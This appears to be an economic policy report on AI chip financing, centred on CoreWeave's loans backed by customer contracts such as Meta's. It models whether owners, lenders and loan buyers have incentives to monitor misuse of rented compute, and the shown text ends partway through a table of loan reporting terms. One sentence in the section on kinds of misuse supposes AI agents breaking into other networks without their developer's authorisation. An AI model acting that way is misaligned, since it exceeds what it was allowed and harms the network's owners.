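# Whether cloud providers and lenders have incentives to monitor how AI compute is used

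## How AI compute is owned, financed and rented

AI compute consists of specialised chips, and the servers and networks around them, that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is their best-known maker. Developers can buy their own hardware, but many rent it from cloud providers, firms that operate computing hardware and sell access to it. The largest general providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Neoclouds are newer providers that mainly rent out AI chips and often buy them with debt. CoreWeave, a New Jersey company that started in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner, is the neocloud whose borrowing is easiest to follow, because it files its loan terms with the US securities regulator.

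Lenders who finance AI chips have money at risk in them for five or six years, so they have some reason to monitor the chips, but it is much less obvious that they have a reason to care what the chips compute.

### The parties to one loan

On 30 March 2026, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, LLC agreed to borrow up to $8.5 billion. This CoreWeave subsidiary is a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists to hold the chips and customer contract for one deal and to borrow against them. The loan money ends up with CoreWeave, which supplies the equipment. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared seven CoreWeave loan agreements and described the parent as selling GPUs to its own vehicles and invoicing them. After the sale, the vehicle owns the equipment and CoreWeave runs it.

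The lenders act as a group through agents. CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) on the loan names MUFG Bank as administrative agent (it handles payments and notices for the group), U.S. Bank Trust Company as collateral agent (it holds the lenders' claim on the assets) and U.S. Bank as depository bank. MUFG and Morgan Stanley arranged the loan. A fund or insurer that owns part of the debt therefore deals with an agent bank. The agent bank deals with the vehicle, which depends on CoreWeave to run the hardware.

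CoreWeave doesn't necessarily own the buildings either. Proximo's *CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VII, LLC*, an entry in a database of infrastructure deals, lists four data centres for the $8.5 billion loan: one at Dalton, one at Chester and two at Ellendale. In Dalton, Georgia, CoreWeave operates through partnerships with Core Scientific. According to The Business Times' *CoreWeave's banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*, Core Scientific is developing data centres in five states and leasing them all to CoreWeave under a 12-year contract that could bring in about $10 billion. A landlord like this provides space, power and cooling.

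The tenant is at the far end of this chain. CoreWeave redacted the customer's name in the filed agreement, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave* (2026), but Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) identifies the customer as Meta, with contracts worth at least $19 billion. Meta, like any other AI developer in its position, has its own users, who have no dealings with CoreWeave.

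### How the loan works

In a secured loan, the borrower pledges assets, called collateral, that the lender may seize if the borrower defaults. The collateral here is substantially everything the vehicle and its subsidiaries own, plus all the shares in the vehicle. Lenders who seize the shares can take over the whole company, including its customer contract, without having to remove the servers.

The vehicle borrows through a delayed draw term loan, drawing the money in stages until June 2027 as it buys equipment, and must repay it all by 31 March 2032. On the floating-rate part, it pays SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing in dollars, plus a margin of 2.25 percentage points. SOFR is the same for every borrower, so the margin reflects how risky lenders think the loan is.

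A covenant is a promise in the loan agreement to do, report or refrain from something while the loan is outstanding. The main financial covenant in this one is a minimum debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash available for paying the debt divided by the interest and principal due:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{cash available for debt service}}{\text{interest and principal due}} \geq 1.15$$

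If $100 million falls due, the vehicle therefore needs at least $115 million available to pay it. Besides missed payments, the causes of default CoreWeave lists include broken covenants, default on certain other debts, a change of control, bankruptcy and "certain adverse events" affecting material contracts. Trouble with the customer contract can therefore put the vehicle in default before any payment is late.

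Lenders' options after a default are mostly untested, but one contract sets them out. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion loan made in June 2025 to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. If xAI defaults, the lenders may take over its 200,000-GPU cluster near Memphis and rent it to other AI companies until the debt is paid, which would make the lenders cloud providers themselves. McNulty worries that they would not know what they were taking over, because a cluster's value depends on its working condition and on the staff who know its faults, and lenders can't observe either.

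A loan is non-recourse when lenders can recover their money only from the collateral and have no claim on the borrower's owner. The $8.5 billion loan is nearly non-recourse, because CoreWeave guarantees it only for specified "bad acts". In this kind of lending, that phrase usually means misconduct by the owner towards the lenders, such as fraud or diverting cash, rather than misuse of the chips.

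So repayment depends on the customer contract. This is usually take-or-pay, meaning the customer reserves capacity for years and owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. The rating agency Morningstar DBRS, as reported in Exame's *Como chips de IA viraram lastro para para empréstimos e dívidas bilionárias* (2026), described Meta's payments under the $8.5 billion loan as tied to contracted capacity, provided that capacity is available. The money goes into the deal's own account, and the lenders are paid first. Meta has to pay if CoreWeave delivers working capacity, regardless of what Meta computes on it.

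These contracts are long and large. According to Boardroom Alpha, a service that summarises company filings, CoreWeave disclosed a single Meta order in April 2026 worth about $21 billion through 2032, with termination for cause. Customers also pay a substantial amount in advance. Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), a newsletter on the site of the venture capital firm Wing, cites CoreWeave's listing prospectus as saying that customers pay 15 to 25% of contract value at signing. CoreWeave's managers reported that some deals in 2026 were prepaid in full.

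### The growth and price of chip-backed debt

Lending against computing hardware existed on a small scale before 2023. On 3 August 2023, CoreWeave (2023) announced a $2.3 billion facility led by two investment firms, Magnetar Capital and Blackstone. Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Gets $2.3 Billion Funding as Cloud Firm Expands in AI* (2023) reported that the collateral included Nvidia chips. CoreWeave said it would spend the money on hiring and on hardware for contracts it had already signed. Data Gravity puts the total interest rate at a reported 11 to 14%, or very roughly 6 to 9 percentage points over SOFR. A facility of up to $7.5 billion, on which the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2024) advised, followed in May 2024.

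CoreWeave closed four more loans of this type in 2026. A company release describes the August loan (CoreWeave, 2026), and UDN's *需求強！CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本* gives the final terms of the December loan, citing Bloomberg. A rating of Baa3 or BBB- and above is investment grade; anything lower is junk.

| 2026 | Limit | Customers behind the loan | Ratings | Margin over SOFR | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
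| March | $8.5 billion | Meta (reported) | A3 / A (low) | 2.25 points | CoreWeave; Data Gravity |
| May | $3.1 billion | Two large companies without investment-grade ratings | Ba2 / BB+ | 4.50 points | CoreWeave |
| August | $2.6 billion | A mix of AI, financial and technology firms, on contracts of about three years | Ba2 / BB+ | 5.50 points | CoreWeave |
| December | $4.35 billion | Meta | Investment grade | 3.00 points | UDN |

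These sums are the most that can be borrowed, and the balances owed are lower. By 30 September 2026, the vehicle in the running example had drawn $4.6 billion of its $8.5 billion. The balances that Cape Fear Advisors took from CoreWeave's quarterly report add up to about $17.6 billion outstanding across seven loans.

The March and May loans make a fairly good natural experiment, because one company runs the hardware behind both, the hardware is broadly the same, and the loans closed less than seven weeks apart. Yet the margin doubled, which adds about $70 million a year in interest on a fully drawn $3.1 billion. Lender protections don't explain the increase, because the May loan had a stronger guarantee and a stricter coverage covenant. CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) on the May loan describes an unconditional parent guarantee of the whole debt and a coverage covenant of 1.35, compared with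 1.15 for the March loan. The obvious remaining difference is who rents the hardware.

Lenders also advance more when the borrower's customers are investment-grade. In one of CoreWeave's older facilities, according to Cape Fear Advisors, loans relying on investment-grade customers cover up to 90% of the cost of the equipment, while loans relying on weaker customers cover 60% and carry a margin of 13 percentage points. Margins for other borrowers follow a similar pattern. Data Gravity reports margins of 2.50 points for the neocloud Nebius in July 2026 and 3.00 points for Lambda in August, with Lambda's loan relying on an investment-grade customer. It reports quotes of 8 to 9 points for small neoclouds without such a customer.

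The December loan is harder to interpret, although it looks like even better evidence. The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta* reported that one of CoreWeave's own bonds was yielding about 16.7% when the banks began selling the loan. A few days earlier, default insurance prices had implied a more than 70% chance that CoreWeave would default within five years. Investors still placed more than $10 billion of orders for the Meta-backed loan, at a yield that the banks had put at 7 to 7.5%. But the bond has no collateral, so the gap in yields reflects both the value of Meta's promise and the value of a claim on the chips, and one can't separate the two, a problem that the comparison of March with May doesn't have.

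The chips still matter to lenders. The August loan has the same ratings as the May loan but costs a percentage point more, probably because it runs for about five years on contracts that average three. For the last two years, the lenders are relying on renewals or new tenants, and so on what ageing GPUs will then rent for, which is hard to know. *AI Compute Financings*, by the rating agency KBRA, points out that a well-placed data centre can keep its value for decades while the chips inside become outdated much faster. Data Gravity reports that the hourly rent of a GPU fell from about $8 in early 2024 to $1.70 in October 2025, then recovered to about $2.35 by March 2026. It also reports that a search of the August loan agreement for valuation terms ("appraisal", "residual value", "loan-to-value") found none. When the contract is long and the customer is strong, lenders hardly need to judge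 what the chips are worth, and they seem to prefer it that way.

By late 2026 this kind of lending had spread well beyond CoreWeave, even as weaker firms found it harder to borrow. CNA's *Exclusive-Neocloud firm Argentum AI in talks for $5 billion AI chip financing* reported in October that SpaceX had secured $40 billion of chip debt with an affiliate of Apollo, an investment firm. Chuang and Liu's *Banks chase risky chip loans* reported that in Asia, banks had taken key roles in roughly $3.8 billion of GPU loans, a market where private credit funds had previously done most of the lending.

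### Where the guarantors stand

A guarantor promises to pay if someone else in the chain does not. CoreWeave is the guarantor for most of its own vehicles. Less commonly, the guarantor is a technology company with an interest in more data centres being built. Google agreed to cover $1.8 billion of the rent that Fluidstack, a neocloud, owes to TeraWulf, a Bitcoin miner turned landlord, if Fluidstack does not pay. This protects both TeraWulf and its lenders. According to Data Gravity, Google received rights to about 8% of TeraWulf's shares in return.

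Nvidia's largest commitment is a guaranty of up to $105 billion on data centres that SB Energy is building for OpenAI. Data Gravity, citing the filed exhibit, reports that the guaranteed value covers the buildings, power supply and transmission but excludes Nvidia's own equipment. Nvidia, which knows most about what GPUs are worth, has therefore not guaranteed a minimum price for them. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), citing remarks by Nvidia's finance chief Colette Kress, adds that the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of compute are under way. In exchange, OpenAI promised that the site would use only Nvidia's hardware.

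CoreWeave's own link to Nvidia has loosened. Data Gravity describes a $6.3 billion Nvidia guarantee of CoreWeave's unsold capacity through 2032. However, MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Sees Under $5 Billion in New Capital Needed for 2027 Backlog* reported that CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said in December 2026 that Nvidia's capacity contract of about $6 billion had been "fully interrupted" and that the capacity was going to other customers. He also said that Nvidia was not backstopping CoreWeave's data centres. The two accounts are compatible if the guarantee only matters when capacity goes unsold, but it would be a mistake to count Nvidia as a standing guarantor of CoreWeave's loans.

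### Four kinds of misuse

"Misuse" covers several different things here, and they leave different traces in the flow of money.

A foreign company that US rules bar from buying advanced chips may rent them instead, directly or through an intermediary, and it can be a reliable payer. This is the only kind of misuse that has visibly affected chip lending. In November 2026 The Business Times reported that billions of dollars in loans tied to Chinese firms were on pause after new US curbs on access to chips. The pause was a reaction to a change in the law, and isn't evidence that any lender had looked at what a borrower's customers were doing.

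Criminals may also break into a legitimate customer's cloud account and run their own work on it. The provider then bills the victim, so the misuse tends to be discovered when the victim disputes the charges.

In a third case, a customer gives its true identity and pays on time, but uses the compute for something dangerous, such as preparing cyberattacks, working on prohibited weapons, or developing hazardous AI systems without safeguards. None of the companies that supply or finance the compute lose money while this goes on.

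Finally, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers) may do things their developer did not authorise, such as breaking into someone else's network. In such cases, the developer has rented the compute properly, intends no harm and may not know what its agents are doing.

In three of these four cases, the rent can keep arriving in full while the harm is under way, and the lenders based their pricing on the rent. For each party in the chain, from the fund that holds part of the debt to the developer named on the contract, the questions are whether it would notice the harm and whether noticing would leave it better off.

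## What monitoring is worth to lenders, owners and the public

Checking what customers do with rented chips costs money every year, misuse is rare, and any check will miss some of it. A company that thinks only of its own accounts will therefore monitor if

$$p \times q \times (L - G) > c$$

where $p$ is the chance of misuse in a given year, $q$ is the chance that monitoring stops misuse that would otherwise continue, $L$ is the company's own loss if it does continue, $G$ is the income the company loses by cutting off the customer, and $c$ is the yearly cost of monitoring. Harm to other people doesn't appear in the formula. It counts only to the extent that it comes back to the company, for instance because victims sue or the authorities seize the hardware.

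The chip owner and the lender each have their own $L$ and $G$ because, under a loan, the owner takes losses before the lender does.

### A worked example

Suppose an owner has chips worth $4.0 billion, counting the rent they bring in, and owes $3.0 billion to a lender who can seize the chips. The remaining $1.0 billion is the owner's equity. The loan is non-recourse, so the owner can lose only its equity. Misuse has a 1% chance of happening in any year, monitoring would stop half of it, and monitoring costs $5 million a year. If the misuse continues, outsiders suffer $10 billion of harm. Assume for now that $G$ is zero, as if the owner could replace the customer at once and at the same rent.

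All of these figures are invented. Nobody has a good estimate of $p$ in particular, and every result below scales with it.

With these numbers, $p \times q$ is 0.5%, so monitoring is worth $5 million a year to a party for every $1 billion it stands to lose. Each party's potential loss depends on how much the misuse reduces the value of the assets.

| Fall in asset value | Owner's loss | Expected gain to owner from monitoring | Lender's loss | Expected gain to lender | Expected gain to outsiders |
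|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion | $2 million | None | None | $50 million |
| $1.5 billion | $1.0 billion | $5 million | $0.5 billion | $2.5 million | $50 million |
| $4.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $5 million | $3.0 billion | $15 million | $50 million |

If the assets lose $0.4 billion, they are still worth $3.6 billion, which covers the debt. The lender has no financial reason to monitor, and the owner would spend $5 million to gain $2 million. Neither monitors, although the benefit to the people at risk would be ten times what monitoring costs.

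A loss of $1.5 billion wipes out the owner's equity and leaves the lender $0.5 billion short. Monitoring is now worth $7.5 million to the two together, which is more than it costs. But the owner would only break even if it paid for monitoring alone, and the lender would lose money if it did. The owner could agree to monitor in return for a lower interest rate. The lender should offer a discount of at most $2.5 million a year, or about 0.08 percentage points on a $3.0 billion loan. CoreWeave's loans carry margins of several percentage points, so a discount that small would be easy to overlook in the negotiation. The owner could also take the discount and then not monitor, unless the lender had some way of checking.

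Whether anyone pays for monitoring depends quite a lot on the split between debt and equity. Applying the 60% and 90% lending limits from CoreWeave's older facility to the example, with the same $1.5 billion loss, shows why. At 60% debt, the owner has $1.6 billion of equity and bears the whole loss, so monitoring is worth $7.5 million to the owner, who pays for it. At 90% debt, the owner has only $0.4 billion to lose, so monitoring is worth $2 million to the owner and $5.5 million to the lender, which might be barely enough for the lender to pay for it. At 75% debt, neither party bears enough of the loss to pay for monitoring alone.

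Once the assets lose more than $2.0 billion, the lender has more at stake than the owner. In the case of a total loss, monitoring would be worth three times its cost to the lender. This is the strongest argument for expecting lenders to monitor, and it has some force, because a lender earns the same interest however well the owner does and has good reason to worry about disasters.

The case for monitoring by lenders has two problems. First, misuse doesn't damage a chip. A GPU that has spent a month preparing cyberattacks can run ordinary work the next day, so the assets would lose more than half their value only if something else happened, such as the authorities confiscating the hardware or a new law shutting out the customers who would have rented it. Second, the table gives the lender the same $q$ and $c$ as the owner, which is generous because the owner runs the machines or hires the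 company that does, while the lender would be working from reports. If the lender's monitoring stopped only 5% of misuse, protection against a total loss would be worth $1.5 million a year to the lender, which is less than the monitoring would cost.

A lender with many chip loans may have more to lose than the example suggests. Suppose it has lent $3.0 billion to each of four owners like this one, and a scandal at one of them leads to new rules that cut the value of each owner's chips by $1.5 billion. The lender loses $2.0 billion in total. Monitoring the owner at fault would have been worth $10 million a year to the lender, compared with $5 million to that owner, which has no reason to care about its competitors' losses. The 2026 pause in loans tied to Chinese firms suggests that such shocks can affect many loans at once, although export policy caused that one, rather than one customer's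 conduct.

### When cutting off the customer costs money

In practice $G$ is rarely zero, because customers sign contracts that last years and rents can change in that time. After a fall in GPU rents like that of 2024 and 2025, an owner who cut off a customer with an older contract might have to accept a much lower rent from the next one.

Suppose first that cutting off the customer costs $0.3 billion, which the owner's equity absorbs, so the lender loses nothing. When misuse would reduce asset values by $0.4 billion, the owner saves only $0.1 billion by stopping it, and its expected gain from monitoring falls from $2 million to $0.5 million. In the $1.5 billion case, the owner's expected gain falls from $5 million to $3.5 million, which is less than monitoring costs. The lender's expected gain stays at $2.5 million. A modest $G$ therefore makes the lender keener than the owner to have the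 customer cut off.

Now suppose that the contract is so valuable that losing it costs $1.2 billion. Cutting off the customer would wipe out the owner and cost the lender $0.2 billion. If the misuse itself would cost only $0.4 billion, acting on it makes both of them worse off:

$$\text{owner: } 0.5\% \times (0.4 - 1.0) = -\$3 \text{ million}$$

$$\text{lender: } 0.5\% \times (0 - 0.2) = -\$1 \text{ million}$$

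(The amounts in brackets are in billions of dollars.) The expected gain to outsiders is still $50 million.

An owner who discovers misuse and is free to ignore it will ignore it, so monitoring is worth zero to that owner and the $5 million spent on it is wasted. The value of monitoring becomes negative only when a contract or the law requires the owner to act on known misuse, and the owner would then pay to stay ignorant. A duty to act on known misuse, without a duty to look for it, can therefore reduce monitoring.

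The formula is too kind to monitoring in another way, because it assumes that the company only ever cuts off guilty customers. If $f$ is the chance that the company wrongly cuts off an innocent one in a given year, the condition becomes

$$p \times q \times (L - G) - (1 - p) \times f \times G > c$$

If $G$ is $0.3 billion and $f$ is 1%, false alarms cost the owner about $3 million a year, which is most of the $3.5 million that monitoring was worth in the $1.5 billion case. Because misuse is rare, innocent customers far outnumber those who misuse compute, so even a fairly accurate test can do more commercial harm than good.

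Monitoring may deter some would-be misusers from signing a contract. The owner benefits from this even if monitoring never catches anyone. The public benefits less, because a customer deterred from one cloud provider can rent from another.

### Where owners and lenders disagree

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, analysed the costs that arise when a firm's managers use money from lenders or outside shareholders. One cost of debt is now called risk-shifting. The owners of an indebted firm keep the gains from a gamble while the creditors bear part of the losses, so the owners will accept gambles that are bad for the firm as a whole.

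A dangerous customer can be a gamble of this kind. Suppose a customer with a doubtful record offers the owner in the example $50 million more in rent than anyone else, but accepting the offer brings a 2% chance of losing the entire $4.0 billion. The expected loss is $80 million, which is more than the extra rent, so the deal is bad for the owner and lender combined. But the owner bears only $20 million of that loss and so has an expected gain of $30 million. The lender bears the other $60 million and gets none of the extra rent. If the disaster would also do $10 billion of harm to outsiders, they bear an expected loss of $200 million.

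A lender who expects the owner to take on riskier customers will charge more at the start or insist on a say in who rents the chips. Either way the owner gets worse loan terms, and so has a reason to offer the lender some control. This risk-shifting argument predicts that lenders will restrain owners who would otherwise rent to any customer with money. The higher margin on CoreWeave's May 2026 loan partly fits this prediction, but those lenders were pricing the risk that a customer stops paying. The argument gives lenders no reason to care about a customer who is dangerous but creditworthy, unless the danger can affect the collateral.

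Collateral complicates the picture, because a lender with enough of it can stop asking questions altogether. Manove, Padilla and Pagano (2001), in *Collateral vs. Project Screening*, built a model of what they called lazy banks. Entrepreneurs need loans for projects that may be good or bad. A good project makes money and a bad one returns nothing. Only a bank can tell which is which, and it has to pay for the screening. Write $b$ for the chance that the project is bad, $F$ for what the bank itself must repay on the money it lends, $V$ for the value of the collateral, and $s$ for the cost of screening. It follows from their set-up that the bank will screen only if

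$$b \times (F - V) > s$$

This condition has the same form as the monitoring inequality, where $F - V$ is the bank's own loss. If the collateral covers the whole loan, the left-hand side is zero and the bank never screens, however cheap screening is.

The bank doesn't mind whether it gets its money back by avoiding bad projects or by seizing assets. Manove and colleagues stressed that the difference is large for society, because screening prevents waste, while collateral only moves wealth from the borrower to the bank after the waste has occurred. They also explained why borrowers might accept collateral in place of screening. In a competitive market, successful applicants pay for the screening of those the bank rejects. Entrepreneurs who think their own projects are probably good would rather pledge collateral than share that cost, so banks stop screening even where it would have been worth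 the cost. In their model, the problem disappears if the bank is a monopolist, since a monopolist takes the whole gain from each project and wants that gain to be as large as possible.

The model deals with projects that fail, but a misused GPU cluster may be a commercial success. This strengthens the case that lenders will be lazy about screening, since a bank in the model loses something on an unsecured bad project, while a lender to a dangerous but solvent customer loses nothing. However, the value of the chips is uncertain enough that few lenders would consider themselves fully covered by them. In a loan like CoreWeave's, the take-or-pay contract serves as the full collateral. When that contract is with Meta, lenders have little reason to screen anything further down the chain.

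The evidence for the model outside chip lending is mixed. Manove and colleagues pointed to findings from the United States and Germany that banks ask for less collateral from firms they know well, which is what we would expect if knowledge can substitute for collateral. But later work on Italian provinces found that more intensive screening went with more collateral. As Manove and colleagues acknowledged, the model also leaves out the possibility that borrowers misbehave after getting the money. That is the problem collateral is best at preventing. So the model is better read as an explanation of how collateral can weaken a lender's incentive to screen borrowers than as evidence that it always does.

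### Harm larger than the owner's assets

The most obvious remedy is to make the owner pay for the harm, so that $L$ rises from $0.4 billion or $1.5 billion to the full $10 billion. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed why this works only in part. A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay all the damages a court might order. In Shavell's simplest illustration, somebody with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000, because either would take everything they have. He also imagined an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility could never lose more than its $100 million.

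In the model, the injurer chooses how much to spend on care. Let $x$ be that spending, $p(x)$ the chance of an accident, which falls as $x$ rises, and $\ell$ the harm. The best choice for society minimises

$$x + p(x)\,\ell$$

An injurer who must pay for all accidents, but whose assets $y$ are smaller than the harm, roughly minimises $x + p(x)\,y$ instead. Such an injurer takes too little care, or none at all if its assets are small enough, and engages in the activity too often. Shavell (2005) later made the same two points in a study of minimum asset requirements.

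The chip owner has $1.0 billion of equity and could cause $10 billion of harm, so it behaves as if the harm were a tenth of its true size. Monitoring is worth at most $5 million a year to this owner, however high the damages go. If a better system stopped the same share of misuse with fewer false alarms and cost $20 million a year, the public would gain $50 million from it, but no owner in this position would buy it voluntarily.

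Putting the chips in a special-purpose vehicle makes $y$ even smaller if victims can reach only the vehicle's assets. CoreWeave's full guarantee of its May 2026 loan doesn't change this, because the guarantee covers payment to the lenders and gives accident victims no claim. A secured lender is normally entitled to its collateral ahead of people with ordinary damages claims, so a large judgment against the owner can wipe out the equity and leave the lender's position largely intact. Liability that falls only on the owner therefore gives the lender little reason to monitor.

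The form of liability also affects how much monitoring is worth to the owner. Under strict liability the owner pays whenever its chips cause harm, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take due care. Shavell found that judgment-proof firms have stronger incentives to take care under negligence. Suppose that the courts treat monitoring as due care and that damages would take all of the owner's $1.0 billion. Under strict liability, monitoring halves a 1% chance of losing $1.0 billion, so it is worth $5 million. Under negligence, an owner who monitors escapes liability even for the misuse it fails to stop, so monitoring removes the whole 1% chance and is worth $10 million. That is twice what monitoring costs, so the owner now monitors.

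One remedy Shavell considered is compulsory insurance. If the insurer can observe how careful a firm is, it will charge careless firms more, and they will take proper care. If it can't, insurance makes things worse, because the firm no longer risks even its own assets. An insurer of AI compute would need to know whether a cloud provider's monitoring works, which isn't easy to establish from outside. Minimum asset rules, by contrast, can exclude owners who might be able to afford insurance. In the example, the expected harm without monitoring is $100 million a year. An owner with $1.0 billion could conceivably pay premiums to cover that, but a rule requiring $10 billion of assets would shut it out.

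Shavell also suggested extending liability to other parties who have money at stake and can control the injurer. A parent company is one such party, and perhaps a lender with strong rights under its loan agreement is another. Direct regulation avoids the problem of injurers having too few assets to pay for the harm they cause, provided the regulator knows what to require and firms must comply before they start.

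Poor firms generally take too little care, but *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* discusses conditions under which they take too much. This can happen because a firm would lose the money it spends on precautions anyway if an accident occurred, so it in effect gets precautions at a discount. With a 1% chance of an accident, the discount on $5 million of monitoring is about $50,000, far too little to matter here. According to the paper, overprecaution also can't occur where precautions only make an accident smaller, as cutting off a customer partway through an attack does.

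### Free-riding among lenders

The example so far has a single lender with $3.0 billion at stake, but large chip loans have many lenders. Suppose ten lenders hold equal shares, and misuse would destroy the whole value of the chips. Monitoring is worth $15 million to the group but only $1.5 million to each member, so no member will pay the full $5 million cost alone. If they split the cost, each would pay $0.5 million and gain $1.5 million. But a member who refuses to contribute still gets the $1.5 million as long as the others go ahead, so each has a reason to leave the bill to the others. If all ten monitored separately, they would spend $50 million, mostly on duplicated work.

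Economists usually explain banks as the solution to this problem. *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond 1984) argues that savers lend to firms through a bank, rather than directly, because the bank monitors the firms on behalf of all the savers. *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond 1996) works through a simple case. A firm borrows $1 million from 10,000 investors, who put in $100 each and want a 5% return. The firm's project pays $1.4 million with probability 0.8 and $1 million with probability 0.2, and only the firm can see which amount it paid.

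Without monitoring, the investors can only threaten to liquidate the firm if it pays less than it promised, and liquidation leaves nothing for anybody. The firm can pay in full four times out of five, so it has to promise $1.3125 million for investors to receive an expected $1.05 million (0.8 × $1.3125 million). One time in five it has only $1 million, which liquidation destroys. Investors who could see the firm's cash would accept that $1 million instead, so monitoring saves an expected $200,000. But monitoring costs $200 per investor, so 10,000 investors checking separately would spend $2 million, twice the size of the loan. A single monitor acting for all of them would spend $200.

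The general condition for delegating is

$$K + D \leq \min[S,\; m \times K]$$

where $K$ is the cost of monitoring once, $m$ is the number of lenders, $S$ is the saving from monitoring, and $D$ is the cost of making sure that the delegate does its job. In the example, delegation pays as long as $D$ is below $199,800.

$D$ is the hard part, because the investors can't tell whether the delegate has monitored anything. Diamond's solution was to have the delegate owe them a fixed sum, as a bank owes its depositors, so that it fails if it collects too little from borrowers. Spreading its money over many loans makes a careful bank unlikely to fail through bad luck. An agent bank in a loan syndicate owes the other lenders no fixed sum, so it doesn't face this penalty for failing to monitor. If the vehicle behind CoreWeave's March 2026 loan defaults, the lenders bear the loss according to their shares,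 and MUFG, as their agent, doesn't have to repay them. Any part of the loan that MUFG holds itself gives it some reason to monitor, in proportion to the amount it holds.

In Diamond's model, the whole of $S$ comes from getting repaid with less waste. His Nobel lecture, *Financial Intermediaries and Financial Crises* (Diamond, 2022), gives the example of a borrower who puts the firm's cash into a shady deal with a brother-in-law. The lecture adds that covenants restricting a borrower's transactions are useful only if the lender can observe those transactions. A promise in a loan agreement that nobody will misuse the chips has the same limit, because a lender who can't see how the chips are used has to learn of a breach from the news or the borrower.

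Lenders can also save money by waiting to investigate. Diamond showed that if they can commit to investigating whenever the borrower defaults, and only then, the expected cost in his example falls from $200 to $40. Waiting is a sensible way to find hidden cash, because lenders can still claim the cash after a default. It doesn't help the victims of misuse, who may be harmed months before the borrower misses a payment, and the borrower may never miss one.

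Rajan and Winton (1995), in *Covenants and Collateral as Incentives to Monitor*, started from a similar worry, that a lender has less reason to monitor when other creditors share the benefit. They argued that loan contracts can restore the incentive by rewarding lenders who monitor. A covenant makes the effective length of the loan depend on monitoring, because a lender who spots a breach can demand early repayment or better terms, while an inattentive one has to wait until the loan is due. The ability to take collateral makes a lender's priority depend on monitoring too, because an attentive lender can secure its claim before other creditors notice the trouble.

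CoreWeave's vehicles leave less room for the second of these rewards because all the lenders in the group share the collateral from the first day, so an attentive member has little left to claim. Covenants can still reward monitoring, but only of what they cover. If a loan's main test is debt service coverage, a lender gains an advantage by watching the borrower's cash. One would have to read the loan documents to know whether chip loans contain covenants on use. *Senior Lender Monitoring and Bankruptcy Inefficiency* notes that most research has looked at covenants when the loan is made, and that there is limited understanding of how banks adjust them as a borrower gets into difficulty.

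Selling the loan weakens the incentive further. Suppose the bank that arranged the $3.0 billion loan sells 95% of it. Monitoring against a total loss was worth $15 million a year to the bank when it held the whole loan, and is now worth $0.75 million. The buyers share the rest of the incentive in small pieces, and they know the borrower less well than the bank did. They can also respond to bad news by selling, which is cheaper than intervening but does not stop the misuse. For example, a fund that hears a worrying rumour about a customer can sell its share before the price falls.

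Many corporate loans end up in collateralised loan obligations, vehicles that buy large numbers of loans and issue their own securities against them. McClane (2020) discusses how the rise of such buyers changed creditors' incentives in a market where covenants had already eroded. The size of any such effect on chip loans is unknown. A bank that arranges loans every month still has a reason to screen them carefully before selling them, because a scandal in one loan would damage buyers' trust and make the next harder to sell. It has much less reason to keep monitoring a loan for the five or six years after the sale, when customers and their workloads may change completely.

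A single fund that held an entire chip loan to maturity would avoid most of these problems, since it would have the full $15 million at stake and could not rely on other lenders to do the monitoring. Private credit funds come closest. Selling a loan to a wide group of investors, as CoreWeave's banks did in December 2026, can lower the owner's interest bill, but it gives each investor less incentive to monitor how the chips are used.

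## What lenders secured on AI chips check

If any lenders have written terms about what AI chips are used for, CoreWeave's May 2026 loan is a likely place to find them. The lenders were relying on two customers without investment-grade ratings, and they got stronger protections than in the March loan. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), dated 15 May, commits them to lend up to $3.1 billion to a special-purpose vehicle, CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC, which must repay the loan by 15 November 2031. Morgan Stanley's lending arm is the administrative agent.

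These terms let lenders track the machines and the money closely, but give them very little information about how customers use the machines. Some of the terms also make it expensive for CoreWeave to cut off a dangerous customer.

CoreWeave redacted parts of the filed copy, describing them as immaterial and commercially sensitive. Most of the redactions hide names and numbers, including the names of both customers. But CoreWeave also removed one whole condition for releasing loan money and the subject of a covenant about maintaining certain GPU servers. The redacted text could conceivably include a term about how the compute is used, so the statements below about missing terms apply only to the visible text of the covenants.

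### Checks before the money moves

Before signing, the lenders' agent collected know-your-customer documents on the vehicle, the company that holds its shares and CoreWeave. Banks run these checks on borrowers under anti-money-laundering law. The loan didn't require the same documents for the companies that rent the chips, but the agent also received signed copies of both customer contracts, so it knows who the customers are and can read anything the contracts say about forbidden uses.

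Each time the vehicle requests funds, it must state how many GPU servers it is buying and how much revenue they should earn under the customer contracts. It can borrow 71.42% of the eligible cost, plus fees. Nearly all the equipment must be at or near the data centre, and the vehicle or its subsidiaries must normally hold title to it. The data halls must have power, with enough under contract to last as long as the customer's contract. In some cases the customer must also confirm in writing, which can be by email, that it has accepted the machines.

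These checks are thorough, and all of them bear on whether the customer will start paying and keep paying.

One restriction does control which customers get the chips. The vehicle may provide computing services only in connection with its two customer contracts, so CoreWeave can't rent this hardware to other customers, except for a redacted category of servers. The definition of the vehicle's services mentions each customer's "end users", but no visible covenant concerns who they are or what they do.

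### Reports and inspections

Once the loan is running, the lenders receive information on a fixed timetable, most of it through the agent.

| What the vehicle provides | When |
|---|---|
| Serial numbers of server racks | Within 60 days of each borrowing |
| Construction and installation report | Within 15 business days of the end of each month |
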